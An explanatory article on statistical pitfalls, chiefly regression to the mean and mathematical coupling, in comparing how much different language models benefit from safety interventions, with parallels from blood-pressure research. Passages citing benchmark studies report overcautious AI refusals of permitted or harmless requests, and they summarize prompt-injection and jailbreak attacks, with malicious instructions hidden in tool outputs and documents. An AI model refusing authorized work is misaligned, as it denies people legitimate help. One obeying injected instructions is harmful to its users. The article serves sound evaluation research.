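# Separating real effects from baseline artifacts when comparing safety interventions across models

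## How safety interventions are compared across models

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, sometimes give harmful answers. Developers can make this rarer by writing safety instructions into the system prompt (the standing text a model receives before every conversation), by adding a filter that blocks dangerous requests or answers, or by training the model further on examples of safe behaviour. Researchers often test an intervention on several models, since a method that helps one may do nothing for another, and then compare how much each model improved. Very often the models that were least safe at the start appear to improve most. Sometimes they really do, but the same pattern can appear when the intervention has the same effect on every model. Medical researchers and psychologists face this problem with patients and test-takers, and they have long argued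 about how to tell the two situations apart.

### A typical study

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested 13 models on a fixed set of requests and changed only the system prompt. The set combined 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, with 450 from XSTest, some harmful and some harmless but alarmingly worded. The system prompts came in eight families with different priorities, such as refusing anything that may enable harm or answering directly where possible. A separate language model, the judge, was shown only the answers and labelled each one as a refusal, a compliant answer or one of four other kinds of response.

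Most studies have two arms: each model answers the same set of prompts once without the intervention and once with it. Because the prompts are the same, a systematic difference between the arms must come from the intervention. This reasoning is sound for any single model, but problems arise when comparing models to see which benefited most.

In *GuardianAgentBench*, Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models 580 office tasks in areas such as email, calendars and customer service. They disturbed about a third of the tasks, for instance with missing data or a malicious instruction hidden in a tool's output. A task counted as correct only if both the final answer and the sequence of tool calls were right. In LlamaIndex, one of the three software frameworks that ran the agents, scores without defenses ranged from 64.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 73.7% for Claude Opus 4.5. Safety instructions in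 the system prompt raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score by 5.5 points, Claude Opus 4.5's by 0.4 and Gemini-3-Pro's by 0.3, but lowered GPT-5.2 Pro's by 0.3.

Naik and colleagues concluded that weaker models respond more to instructions. They pointed out that DeepSeek-V3.2 was unusually prone to picking the wrong tool, the sort of mistake that written guidance can fix. This explanation is sensible, but whether there is a real difference to explain depends on what the scores measure and how precisely.

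### Rates, baselines and change scores

The refusal rate is the share of prompts that a model declines. A higher rate is safer on harmful prompts, but on benign prompts the rate measures over-refusal, because each refusal is a mistake. One intervention can raise both rates, so a study that reports only refusals of harmful prompts would miss the over-refusal. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a study of models that take images as well as text, reports that over-refusal by Qwen3-VL reached 43.7% on one set of harmless questions under a safety prompt. Such a study would also miss a similar problem in agents. In *AgentBoundary*, Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.5 behaved safely in 99.5% of tasks that looked routine but involved a forbidden action, yet completed only 28.7% of tasks that looked risky but were authorized.

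In a jailbreak, someone rewords or pads a harmful request to get it past a model's safety training. Researchers testing models against jailbreaks usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that the judge counts as having produced the harmful result, so a lower rate is safer.

A model's baseline is its score before the intervention or in a control condition without it. The change score is the score with the intervention minus the baseline. If a model refuses 80% of harmful prompts without a safety prompt and 90% with it, the change score is +10 percentage points. If its attack success rate falls from 40% to 15%, the change score is −25 percentage points, which is an improvement because lower is better on this measure.

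A model's baseline score depends on the conditions under which it is measured. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) ran one well-known automated attack against one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and varied only technical details such as the template that wraps the conversation and the model's numerical precision. Among reasonable setups with a system message, attack success ranged from 71% to 85%. Without the system message, it was 47%. A baseline from one paper and a defended score from another can therefore differ widely even if the defence has no effect.

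### True rates and observed rates

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem of comparing attack success rates with a clinical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive three years, against 40% on the standard one. Survival is higher in the trial, but the claim that the treatment is better concerns patients outside it. Similarly, the observed attack success rate is the share seen in a finite, imperfectly judged test, while people want to compare the true rate, which is the long-run probability of the behaviour. The paper also stresses that the judge is only a proxy, often a highly imperfect one, for the criterion that researchers care about. Using more prompts reduces sampling error, which has a simple formula, but does not correct the judge's errors.

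Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool of similar questions. If a model shows the behaviour on a share p of n independent prompts, the standard error of that share, the typical distance between the observed rate and the true one, is

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n ).

If a model refuses 80 of 100 fresh prompts, its refusal rate has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval, about two standard errors either way, runs from 72% to 88%.

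A second run on the same 100 prompts would usually vary less than a run on fresh ones, because part of the variation comes from which prompts were chosen. NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes the two cases in its report AI 800-3. As the news site ExecutiveGov summarizes it, benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is performance across a broader population of similar questions. The formula above applies to generalized accuracy, which is what claims about a model's safety are normally about.

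A standard error of four points is fairly typical in this field. Beyer and colleagues found that the common safety test sets hold only 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and that some studies use as few as 40, which gives a standard error of 6.3 points at a measured rate of 80%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many prompts. The best models are tested on even fewer prompts because of cost. Gupta and Tanwisuth ran ten open-weight models on 850 requests each, but ran the three proprietary models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 28 to 30.

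The formula also fails where safety researchers would most like to use it. If a model refuses all 100 harmful prompts, its standard error is zero, which would imply that it is certain to refuse the next thousand. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) showed in simulations that intervals built this way are too narrow in small tests. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time. They recommend other methods, including the Wilson interval, which runs from about 96% to 100% for 100 refusals out of 100.

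A change score includes the sampling errors of both arms. For the model that went from 80% to 90%, with 100 prompts in each arm, the standard errors are 4 and 3 points. If the arms used separate prompts, the standard error of the 10-point gain is √(4² + 3²) = 5 points. Using the same prompts in both arms reduces this error, because a prompt that is hard in one arm tends to be hard in the other, so some of the sampling error cancels. Miller gives the correction, which subtracts twice the product of the two standard errors and their correlation inside the square root. With a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the gain drops from 5 points to 3.6.

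With 580 tasks and a score near 64%, one arm of the GuardianAgentBench comparison has a standard error of about 2 points. DeepSeek-V3.2 gained 5.5 points, with a standard error of about 2.8 if the two arms are independent, which is decent evidence that the instructions helped this model. The claim about weaker and stronger models is harder to support because it depends on a difference between gains. DeepSeek-V3.2 gained 5.1 points more than Claude Opus 4.5, and the standard error of that difference is about 3.8 points, again assuming independent runs. The true error is probably smaller because the runs share tasks, but comparing gains still takes considerably more data than measuring either one.

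### Odds and odds ratios

Statisticians often prefer to express a change in probability using odds rather than percentage points. The odds of a behaviour with probability p are p/(1 − p). If an intervention raises a model's refusal rate from 80% to 90%, the odds of refusal rise from 0.8/0.2 = 4, or four refusals for every answer, to 0.9/0.1 = 9. The odds ratio is the factor by which the intervention multiplies the odds, here 9/4 = 2.25. The log-odds is the natural logarithm of the odds, and it rises by 0.81, from 1.39 to 2.20. Unlike a percentage, the log-odds has no upper or lower limit.

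### What equal benefit would look like

Comparing a safety intervention across models requires knowing what relation between baseline and change would appear if the intervention worked equally well on every model. Few studies address this explicitly. The relation may not be zero, so a nonzero correlation between low baselines and large gains is not enough to show that the intervention works better on models with low baselines.

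Tu (2016), in *Testing the relation between percentage change and baseline value*, examined a closely related problem in medicine. Researchers there test whether patients with higher starting values show larger percentage changes, but the usual test can mislead because its null hypothesis, the result expected if there is no relation, is wrong. Tu's replacement tests whether the standard deviation divided by the mean is the same before and after treatment. It should be if percentage change is unrelated to the starting value, since a uniform cut of, say, 20% shrinks the standard deviation and the mean by the same factor. Tu's test is specific to percentage change, but comparisons of safety interventions can follow the same order, first deriving the result that equal benefit would produce and then comparing the data with it.

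A defence that stops the same share of attacks on every language model will produce larger absolute improvements on the models that were more vulnerable to begin with. In *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks*, Ramakrishnan and Balaji (2025) tested seven older models with documents that contained hidden malicious instructions. Their combined defence cut the average attack success rate from 73.2% to 8.7%, a reduction of 88.1%. If it had removed exactly that share of the successful attacks on every model, the rate would have fallen by 72.5 points on Mistral 7B, the most vulnerable at 82.3%, and by 54.1 points on Claude 2.1, the least vulnerable at 61.4%. The 18-point difference between these improvements would have come entirely from the models' baselines. Ramakrishnan and Balaji did report larger absolute gains for the more vulnerable models and similar relative gains across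 models, which they took as a sign that the defence addresses a general weakness rather than the quirks of particular models. Someone who saw only the absolute gains could have concluded instead that the defence's effectiveness depended on the model.

Three main factors can create a false relation between a model's baseline score and its gain from an intervention. The first is noise. A model that scored low partly through bad luck will tend to score higher next time, and the recovery looks like a benefit of the intervention. The second is the limit on scores, because a model already near the best possible score cannot improve much. In *SAID* (2025), a jailbreak defence lowered the average harmfulness score from 4.34 to 1.05 on Vicuna-7B but only from 1.55 to 1.03 on Llama2-7B, which had "less room for improvement". The third is the choice of scale, since gains that are equal as proportions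 or odds ratios can be unequal in percentage points.

None of these artifacts rules out a real difference, and the same data can contain both. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) tracked test questions in two model families and found that accuracy mostly rose on questions where it started low and mostly fell on questions where it started high, as it would if the changes were an artifact. But an artifact that depends only on the starting score can't explain why Llama 3.1 got worse at physics and better at law while Qwen 3 did the reverse.

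### What depends on the answer

Developers and their customers use these comparisons to decide which models get a safeguard. *MCP-SafetyBench* (2025) reports a test of one safety prompt on 13 models connected to outside tools. Attack success fell on seven of them, by as much as 8.98% on o4-mini, and rose on six, by as much as 5.30% on Kimi-K2. The paper recommends targeted defences over one universal prompt. That is good advice if the prompt would help and harm the same models in a second test. If much of the spread is noise, a company that follows the advice will withhold the prompt from some models without good reason. The 0.01% rise on Claude-3.7-Sonnet, for example, is too small to justify withholding it.

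It is a mistake to drop a safeguard from strong models because their gains look negligible. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that safety instructions in the system prompt of claude.ai, the company's chat site, improved the handling of harmful requests. Anthropic found the same for Claude Opus 5, which already had a high rate of harmless responses. A gain from 98% to 99% would halve the remaining failures, which matters for a model with millions of users.

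Claims that a method generalizes also depend on comparisons across models. Yang and colleagues called their correction method for agents "portable" after it raised the completion of authorized tasks in all ten configurations they tried. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) proposes saving money by choosing a defence on a few development models and then applying it to many others. For each development model, the researchers tried 220 candidate defences on 99 attacks and kept the one with the lowest attack success rate. With so many candidates and so few attacks, the chosen defence probably did well partly by luck, so its score on the development model overstates how well it works. The researchers therefore also tested the chosen defences on other models with 550 attacks, and those results are the relevant evidence on whether the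 defences transfer.

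## Blood pressure: noise that links the starting value to the change

Doctors who treat high blood pressure have long asked whether patients with higher readings respond more to treatment. The question about safety interventions has the same form, with models in place of patients. Chiolero, Paradis and colleagues (2013), in *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable*, recount that many drug trials found a strong link between a high initial pressure and a large fall. Researchers concluded that the drugs were more potent in patients with very high pressure. The link disappeared when a group re-analysed the question in 1985 with more suitable statistics.

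Blood pressure readings are noisy because pressure varies over short periods and measurement adds errors. Some patients with very high readings on the first day really have very high pressure, while others have moderately high pressure that happened to read higher that day. Patients in the second group will probably have lower readings next time, with or without a drug. This tendency for extreme measurements to be followed by less extreme ones is called regression to the mean.

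### Oldham's objection

The usual analysis correlates each patient's change with the baseline. In 1962 the statistician P. D. Oldham objected that the change is the final value minus the baseline, so the baseline enters both variables. A correlation that arises this way is called mathematical coupling. Beggs, Briscoe and colleagues (2020), in *Intervention differential effects and regression to the mean*, complain that some researchers still recommend the analysis Oldham criticized.

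An extreme case shows how strong the effect can be. Let x₁ be the baseline and x₂ the final value, and suppose that the two are completely unrelated but have the same variance, s². Then

covariance of x₁ and (x₂ − x₁) = 0 − s² = −s²

standard deviation of (x₂ − x₁) = √(s² + s²) = s√2

correlation = −s² / (s × s√2) = −1/√2 ≈ −0.71.

Two columns of random numbers are therefore enough to make low scorers seem to improve and high scorers seem to get worse. *An unbiased method of assessing the influence of baseline on change*, a guide from MRC CBU, a research unit in Cambridge, gives an example with ten random pairs. The baseline correlated at 0.60 with the fall from baseline, even though the two columns had no connection.

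Two readings from the same patient are usually related, which weakens the correlation between baseline and change. If the readings have equal variances and a correlation of ρ, the correlation between baseline and change is −√((1 − ρ)/2). Beggs and colleagues simulated the body mass index of 5,000 men at two times, with no treatment and a correlation of 0.85 between the two measurements. The simulations gave −0.27, as the formula predicts, and the result was statistically significant in every run. Testing this correlation against zero is therefore useless, and a larger sample only makes the false finding look more certain.

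A strong negative correlation can also be real. If the measurements were perfect and patients' final pressures were unrelated to their initial ones, the treatment would have erased the original differences between patients, and the highest pressures would really have fallen most. The share of the correlation that is an artifact depends on how much of the baseline variation is noise.

### How noise tilts the slope

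A patient's observed baseline is x₁ = T + e₁, where T is the true value and e₁ is noise. The final reading is x₂ = T + D + e₂, where D is the true change and e₂ is fresh noise. The true change may depend on the true baseline:

D = a + B·T + z.

Here a is a constant, B is the true slope, and z covers differences in response unrelated to the baseline. If B is 0, the average benefit is the same at every baseline. For refusal rates, a B of −0.2 would mean that a model starting 10 points lower truly gains 2 points more.

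Reliability, written L, is the share of the observed variance in baselines that reflects true differences. In symbols, L = var(T)/var(x₁).

The slope of observed change on observed baseline is their covariance divided by the variance of x₁. True differences contribute B × var(T) to the covariance. The noise e₁ contributes −var(e₁), because it enters the baseline with a plus sign and the change with a minus sign. Dividing by the variance of x₁ gives

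observed slope = B·L − (1 − L).

Noise thus multiplies the true slope by L and adds a spurious slope of −(1 − L). If the intervention works equally well at every baseline, the true slope is zero and the entire observed slope is spurious.

*When correcting for regression to the mean is worse than no correction* (Fontanari and Santos, 2025) illustrates this with systolic blood pressure. The standard deviation was 13.6 mmHg (millimetres of mercury) for true pressures between people and 9.1 mmHg for the noise. The reliability is then 0.69, so a drug that helps everyone equally produces a slope of −0.31 when the change is regressed on the first reading. A patient whose first reading was 20 mmHg above average would seem to get about 6 mmHg of extra benefit.

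The random differences in response, z, do not appear in the formula. They scatter the points around the line but do not tilt it.

Plotting final values against baselines, rather than changes against baselines, removes the coupling but not the effect of noise, which makes the slope L(1 + B) instead of 1 + B. Fontanari and Santos attribute coupling to how researchers calculate change and regression to the mean to how they measure.

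More elaborate models can have the same problem. Sorjonen, Ingre and colleagues (2023), in *Dangers of including outcome at baseline as a covariate*, studied latent change score models, which psychologists use to estimate change as a hidden variable. In simulations of 10,000 people whose true scores never changed, other traits still appeared to predict change when the analysis adjusted for the initial score. Sorjonen and colleagues suggest running such an analysis backward in time as a check. Regression to the mean works in both directions, since the scores before and after an unusually bad one are both probably better. An effect that looks like improvement in both directions is therefore suspect.

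For safety interventions, a simple version of this check is to rank the models by their scores with the intervention instead of their baseline scores. If every model benefits equally and the noise is similar with and without the intervention, the slope changes sign, and the lowest scorers now appear to have gained least.

### What this means for refusal rates

A refusal rate near 80%, measured on 100 prompts, has a standard error of 4 points, or a noise variance of 16. If the models' true rates also have a standard deviation of 4 points, the reliability is 16/(16 + 16) = 0.5. An intervention that adds the same number of points to every model will then produce a slope of −0.5 between the starting value and the change. A model that measured 10 points below average would appear to gain 5 points more than an average model.

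If the true rates have a standard deviation of 15 points, the reliability is 225/241, or 0.93, and the slope is only about −0.07. The same 10-point difference in baseline would produce a false extra gain of 0.7 points.

The table gives the slope that an equal benefit would produce for tests of different sizes, assuming refusal rates near 80% and separate prompts in the two arms.

| Standard deviation of true rates | 40 prompts | 100 prompts | 400 prompts |
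|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | −0.91 | −0.80 | −0.50 |
| 4 points | −0.71 | −0.50 | −0.20 |
| 8 points | −0.38 | −0.20 | −0.06 |
| 15 points | −0.15 | −0.07 | −0.02 |

Noise matters most when the models are nearly tied or the test is small. If several leading models all refuse about the same share of harmful prompts, noise alone can easily produce a steep slope. It cannot do so when the models range from poorly defended to very cautious, unless the test is tiny. If a study with that wide a range finds a slope of −0.5 using 400 prompts per model, the slope must come from a real difference or from the scale and its limits.

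Most studies use the same prompts in both arms, which cancels part of the sampling error, so the table overstates the problem for them. If the two arms have equal noise and their errors have correlation r, the false slope shrinks from −(1 − L) to −(1 − r)(1 − L). For r = 0.5, the slope of −0.5 becomes −0.25.

The GuardianAgentBench result, in which the weakest of six models gained most from safety instructions, is a borderline case. If the six baseline scores were spread roughly evenly over their 9.5-point range, their standard deviation was about 3.6 points. With a standard error of about 2 points, the reliability of the baselines was about 0.7. Even if all six models benefited equally, the slope of change against baseline would then be near −0.3, and DeepSeek-V3.2, at the bottom, would appear to gain almost 3 points more than Claude Opus 4.5, at the top. The actual difference was 5.1 points.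 The remaining 2 points are well within the error of the comparison, so noise alone could explain the result. Noise probably contributed less than this estimate because the two arms shared their tasks, but these scores do not establish that weaker models respond more.

A doctor needs repeated readings to find out how noisy a blood pressure measurement is, but AI researchers can calculate the sampling variance of a refusal rate with the formula p(1 − p)/n. Subtracting it from the observed variance between models gives an estimate of the true variance. This estimate is probably too high, because the formula covers only sampling error. Chiolero and colleagues similarly warn that a few blood pressure readings at one visit may miss much of a person's normal variation. Changing a language model's conversation template or numerical precision can also change its score, and rerunning the test with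 the same settings will not reveal this variation.

### Blomqvist's correction

In 1977 the Swedish statistician Nils Blomqvist showed how to recover the true slope if the amount of noise is known. Writing k for 1 − L, the share of the baseline variance that is noise, the formula for the observed slope can be turned around:

B = (observed slope + k) / (1 − k).

For the blood pressure figures, k is 0.31. An observed slope of −0.31 therefore corresponds to a true slope of 0, and an observed slope of −0.5 corresponds to a true slope of about −0.28.

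The correction can reverse a conclusion. Svärdsudd and Blomqvist (1978), in *A New Method for Investigating the Relation between Change and Initial Value*, applied it to blood pressure measurements taken over time, and the relation between initial pressure and change went from significantly negative to significantly positive. Random errors made up 65–80% of the observed change.

Chiolero and colleagues tested the method against several others in simulations of 500 children whose body mass index rose between the ages of 5 and 10. Heavier children truly gained more, with a correlation of 0.6 between the true baseline and the true rate of change. The ordinary correlation was only slightly too low when measurement error was small (reliability about 0.95), but the bias was much larger when half of the baseline variance was noise (reliability 0.5). The true slope over the five years was +0.5, but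 at the lower reliability the slope formula gives an expected observed slope of 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25, which would suggest that lighter children gained more.

Blomqvist's correction gave the right answer when averaged over 1,000 simulated studies, whether the measurement errors were small or large and whether the children's growth varied a little or a lot. The correction requires knowing the amount of noise, and when Chiolero and colleagues used too low a figure, the estimate remained too negative. A model fitted to all six yearly measurements also gave the right answer, but such models need more than two measurements per child.

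Blomqvist's correction gives the right slope on average, but in a single small study the corrected slope can be further from the truth than the uncorrected one. Fontanari and Santos simulated samples of 100 patients and found that the corrected slope had about twice the sampling variance of the uncorrected one. With fewer than 50 patients, it sometimes took extreme values, because the observed variance in a small sample can fall close to the noise variance, which brings the denominator of the correction close to zero. Comparisons of safety interventions often include six to thirteen models, so the correction will rarely be usable unless the models differ widely, in which case there is little to correct.

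### Comparing the slope with the right null value

Fontanari and Santos recommend leaving the slope uncorrected and comparing it with −(1 − L), the value expected if everyone benefits equally. In one of their simulated samples, where the drug helped everyone equally on average, the slope was −0.42 (95% confidence interval −0.57 to −0.29). Testing this slope against zero would have led to the false conclusion that benefit differed. The interval includes the correct null value of −0.31, so the sample provides no evidence of a difference.

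The same comparison is useful even when the reliability is unknown, because it shows how reliable the measurements must be to rule out equal changes. Fontanari and Santos re-examined data on 30 lizards, which biologists had used to ask whether animals with low heat tolerance gain more tolerance after exposure to heat. The slope was −0.87, with an interval from −1.26 to −0.42. Equal gains remain plausible if the reliability is 0.585 or lower. If heat tolerance is measured as reliably as systolic blood pressure, at 0.69, equal gains can be ruled out. Reliability in animal studies is often lower than either figure. A 2012 survey found a median of 0.30 for physiological traits and 0.48 for behavioural ones.

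Earlier analyses of lizard data used a permutation test, which shuffles the second measurements among the animals and recalculates the correlation. Shuffling destroys any relation between an animal's first and second measurements, so the test compares the data with a true slope of −1, where the treatment erases all initial differences. The relevant comparison is with a slope of 0. Someone who shuffled defended scores among language models would make the same mistake.

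Fontanari and Santos are especially critical of a correction that Donald Berry and colleagues proposed in 1984 and that later became popular in ecology. It requires only the correlation ρ between the two sets of scores, with no information about noise, and it always raises the slope by 1 − ρ. The correction attributes a low correlation entirely to noise, although a real dependence on the baseline or differences in how individuals respond can also cause one.

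Suppose the true slope in the blood pressure example is −0.5 and individual responses vary around it with a standard deviation of 10 mmHg. The uncorrected slope is −0.65, which somewhat exaggerates the effect. Berry's correction changes it to −0.03, which almost completely hides a large real effect. The correction can also create a false effect. If the measurements were perfect and the true slope were 0, it would produce a slope of +0.19.

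Data on 111 blue tits show how far the methods can disagree. Biologists wanted to know whether birds with longer telomeres, the protective caps on chromosomes, lose telomere length faster. The uncorrected slope of loss on initial length was 0.77. Berry's correction reduced it to roughly zero, and Blomqvist's to 0.52. Given a published reliability of 0.48, noise alone would produce an uncorrected slope of 0.52, which is just inside the observed slope's confidence interval, whose lower limit was 0.517. The data are therefore barely compatible with no relation between initial length and loss, and they are not strong evidence that there is none.

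### Oldham's test

Oldham also proposed an alternative, which needs no estimate of the noise. His test correlates the change with the average of the two scores instead of with the baseline. The covariance of these quantities is

covariance of (x₂ − x₁) and (x₁ + x₂)/2 = (var(x₂) − var(x₁)) / 2,

because the terms that contain both x₁ and x₂ cancel. The correlation is zero exactly when the two variances are equal, so Oldham's test is really a comparison of the spread before and after. If the lowest scorers truly gain most, scores should bunch together. If noise is equal in the two sets of measurements, it widens both by the same amount and leaves the difference alone. *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule*, a paper on recovery after stroke, prefers to report the ratio of the variances directly, which makes it clearer what the test measures.

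The test works well when its assumptions hold. Beggs and colleagues simulated a weight-loss programme. When the programme helped everyone equally, the test gave an average correlation of 0.00, and about 5% of runs produced false positives. When heavier men truly lost more, which reduced the standard deviation from 5 to 4 units, the correlation was −0.39 and the test detected the effect in every run.

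Oldham's test assumes, among other things, that individuals do not differ in their response for reasons unrelated to the baseline. Such differences add variance to the final scores. In the blood pressure example, response differences with a standard deviation of 10 mmHg would produce an Oldham's correlation of about +0.19 even though the true slope is zero. They can also hide a real effect. If the true slope were about −0.32, it would reduce the variance of the final scores by as much as the response differences increased it, and Oldham's correlation would be zero. Safety interventions probably rarely meet this assumption, since models differ in how well they follow instructions regardless of how often they refused before.

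Unequal noise is another problem, and it is hard to avoid with percentages. Suppose an intervention raises every model's refusal rate by 10 points, from around 80% to around 90%, with 100 fresh prompts in each arm. The noise variance falls from 16 to 9, because percentages vary less by chance near their limits. If the true rates have a standard deviation of 4 points across models, the total variance falls from 32 to 25, and Oldham's correlation is about −0.15 even though every model gained the same amount. Using more prompts in one arm than in the other would distort the comparison in a similar way.

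Chiolero and colleagues also object that Oldham's test relates change to the average of the starting and final values, when the researcher wanted to relate it to the starting value. In their simulations, Oldham's correlation was slightly too high when measurement errors were small and too low when they were large. They acknowledge that some statisticians think Blomqvist's method fails to deal with regression to the mean caused by individual differences in response. The algebra supports Chiolero and colleagues on this point, and in their simulations the method was accurate at both levels of variation they tried. Oldham's test remains a reasonable check when responses vary little and noise is similar in both arms.

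At least part of the link between initial blood pressure and the response to treatment turned out to be real. Sumner, Meredith and colleagues (1988), in *Initial blood pressure as a predictor of the response to antihypertensive therapy*, studied 255 people who received a placebo or one of five types of drug. Initial pressure correlated significantly with the change in pressure in every group, including the placebo group. Oldham's method weakened all six correlations, but five remained significant. In 43 patients with high blood pressure, Sumner and colleagues also related the size of the effect to drug concentration, and found that patients with higher initial pressure were more sensitive to all four drugs examined.

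This is fair evidence that some of the relation is real, but it is weaker than it looks because Sumner and colleagues used each person's minimum pressure as the final value. The minimum of several readings tends to fluctuate less than a single reading. If the initial pressure came from only one or two readings, unequal noise could have produced part of the relation that remained after applying Oldham's method.

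### Measuring the baseline twice

Many of these difficulties disappear if researchers measure the baseline more than once. They can use the first measurement to place each patient or model on the horizontal axis and a separate one to calculate the change. The two axes then share no noise, so a benefit that is equal across patients or models gives a slope of zero. Chiolero and colleagues found that this method still underestimates real relations because the measurement on the horizontal axis contains noise. The expected slope is the true slope times the reliability (B × L), so at a reliability of 0.5, a true slope of −0.4 would appear as −0.2.

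They also warn that two baseline measurements made close together may share errors, which would bring back some of the spurious negative slope. In a safety test, the remedy is to use different prompts for each baseline measurement. A researcher with 400 harmful prompts could use 200 of them to rank the models without the intervention and the other 200 to calculate each model's change. This requires no extra prompts, although each half gives noisier results than the full set.

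A control group serves a similar purpose, and it becomes essential when researchers choose whom to treat based on baseline scores. Beggs and colleagues repeated their simulations using only men with a body mass index of at least 30, as a weight-loss programme might. This cutoff made the baselines artificially similar, and the later measurements spread out again. Oldham's test gave a correlation of +0.38 when there was no difference in benefit, with false positives in every run. When heavier men did benefit more, it gave +0.13, although the correlation should have been negative.

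Comparing the treated group with an untreated group chosen in the same way brought the false positive rate back to about 5%, because regression to the mean affects both groups, but it did not recover the correct size of the effect. A company that tries a new filter only on its worst-scoring models would need the same comparison, which it could make by running those models a second time without the filter. Researchers who retest only the prompts a model failed would need a control too.

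### Building the null from the data

When no extra baseline run exists, researchers can estimate the effect of noise by reshuffling the measurements within each individual. Vero and Torres (2026) used this method in *Fisher-Rao Distance Detects Shifts in Kinematic Profiles under Cognitive Load*, a study of drawing movements. Healthy adults connected numbered targets on a tablet, then did a harder version in which they alternated between numbers and letters. Vero and Torres divided each recording into short windows and measured how often the pen's fluctuations entered a regime of unusually extreme values and how extreme the fluctuations became.

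People who were furthest from the group's typical pattern in the easy task changed most in the hard one. The correlations between baseline and change were −0.89 for frequency and −0.81 for severity. To find out how much of this was an artifact, Vero and Torres pooled each person's windows from both tasks and divided them at random into two new sets of the original sizes. The new sets differed only by chance, so any correlation between their baseline and change had to be an artifact. Over many repetitions the average correlations were −0.31 and −0.40, and very few random divisions produced values as extreme as the observed ones (p = 0.0002 and 0.0024). Oldham's correlations were also negative, at −0.51 and −0.43, and Vero and Torres concluded that the convergence was real.

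Their random re-partition is a much better null than shuffling scores between people, because it preserves lasting differences between them. But it probably understates the noise in this study. Each window covered 800 measurements and began only 25 after the previous one, so neighbouring windows were almost identical. Random division puts near-copies in both sets, which makes them more alike than two separate recordings would be even if the task had no effect. The study was also small, with 17 people in this analysis, and everyone did the easy task first.

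The method is easy to apply to safety tests, where separate prompts replace the overlapping windows. For each model and prompt, a researcher randomly swaps or keeps the labels on the two results, with and without the intervention, then recalculates every model's baseline and change and fits the slope again. Repeating this a few thousand times shows the range of slopes that chance produces. Swapping within prompts keeps the advantage of using the same prompts in both arms, and the method also works when models were tested on different numbers of prompts.

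Pooling the arms simulates an intervention with no effect on any model, but researchers usually want to know whether a working intervention helps all models equally. The difference is small when the average effect is small. If a safety prompt raises refusals from 50% to 90%, however, pooling gives rates near 70%, where the noise and the differences between models may differ from those at the actual baseline. A researcher can instead simulate an equal benefit by estimating each model's true baseline, adding the same improvement to all of them and drawing new test results. This requires deciding what "the same improvement" means, because a model that already refuses 95% of harmful prompts cannot gain another 40 points.

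## Retesting the prompts a model failed: sampling noise and judge error

Researchers who want to make a model safer often collect the prompts it failed, apply a fix and test those prompts again. The retest usually shows fewer failures because some of the original failures happened by chance, an effect known as regression to the mean.

Suppose a model refuses each of 100 harmful prompts with probability 0.8. One run produces about 20 failures. If a researcher retests only those 20, with no intervention, the model will refuse about 16 of them, and the refusal rate on this set will appear to rise from 0% to 80%. Retesting the other 80 prompts would produce about 16 new failures, so the rate over all 100 prompts would still be about 80%.

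The example is extreme because every prompt is equally hard. If the model always refused 80 of the prompts and always answered the other 20, all 20 would fail again. Most real sets of prompts fall somewhere in between. A prompt with refusal probability θ fails one run and passes the next with probability θ(1 − θ). Let m be the average refusal rate and L the reliability of a single run, here across prompts rather than models. The average of θ(1 − θ) is then m(1 − m)(1 − L). Dividing by the share of failures, 1 − m, gives the expected refusal rate when the failed prompts are simply run again:

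expected refusal rate on retest = m(1 − L).

### How stable refusals are

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often models change whether they refuse when given the same prompt repeatedly. Four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered 876 harmful prompts from BeaverTails, a public dataset for AI safety. Each model answered each prompt 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures (temperature controls how randomly the model chooses words). A judge model labelled each of the 70,080 answers as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. The label changed at least once across the 20 answers for 18.4% of prompts on Gemma 3 12B, 26.3% on Qwen 2.5 7B, 27.3% on Llama 3.1 8B and 27.7% on Qwen 3 8B.

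These flip rates make the models look less consistent than they are. A single differing answer in 20 runs counts as a flip, so a prompt that a model refuses 99% of the time still has an 18% chance of flipping. Some flips also come from the changes in temperature or from judge errors. Agreement with the majority of the 20 runs is a more useful measure for retests. A single run agreed with that majority on 92.4% of prompts, and with three runs, agreement rose to 95%.

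Llama 3.1 8B failed to refuse in about 17% of its answers, according to Larsen's main judge. If a single run differs from the usual result on 7.6% of prompts, at most about 7% of all prompts can fail one run and pass the next, which is about 40% of the failures. Retesting only the failed prompts could therefore show a gain of up to roughly 40 points with no intervention. That is half the gain in the worked example but still larger than most real effects. Larger models may be more stable, but Larsen did not test any.

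Lowering the temperature from 1 to zero reduced the share of prompts that flipped from 19.6% to 9.5%. The remaining flips may be due to small differences in GPU arithmetic.

Chance can also hide failures among the prompts that a model passed. A prompt that fails 10% of the time has a 59% chance of passing five runs in a row. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) therefore tries to predict, from prompts' wording and similarity to other prompts, which ones with no observed failures would fail in deeper testing.

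### The Reliable Change Index

Clinical psychologists have a standard way to decide whether one patient's change exceeds measurement error. Neil Jacobson and Paula Truax published it in 1991 as the Reliable Change Index. *Beyond the Mean* applies it to language models, with test questions in place of patients and repeated answers in place of repeated measurements. For each question,

RCI = (p₂ − p₁) / S, where S = √(SEM₁² + SEM₂²) and SEM = SD × √(1 − reliability).

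Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of correct answers from the old and new versions of a model. SD is the standard deviation of these shares across questions. SEM is the standard error of measurement, the typical error in one share. An index above 1.96 counts as a reliable improvement and one below −1.96 as a reliable deterioration.

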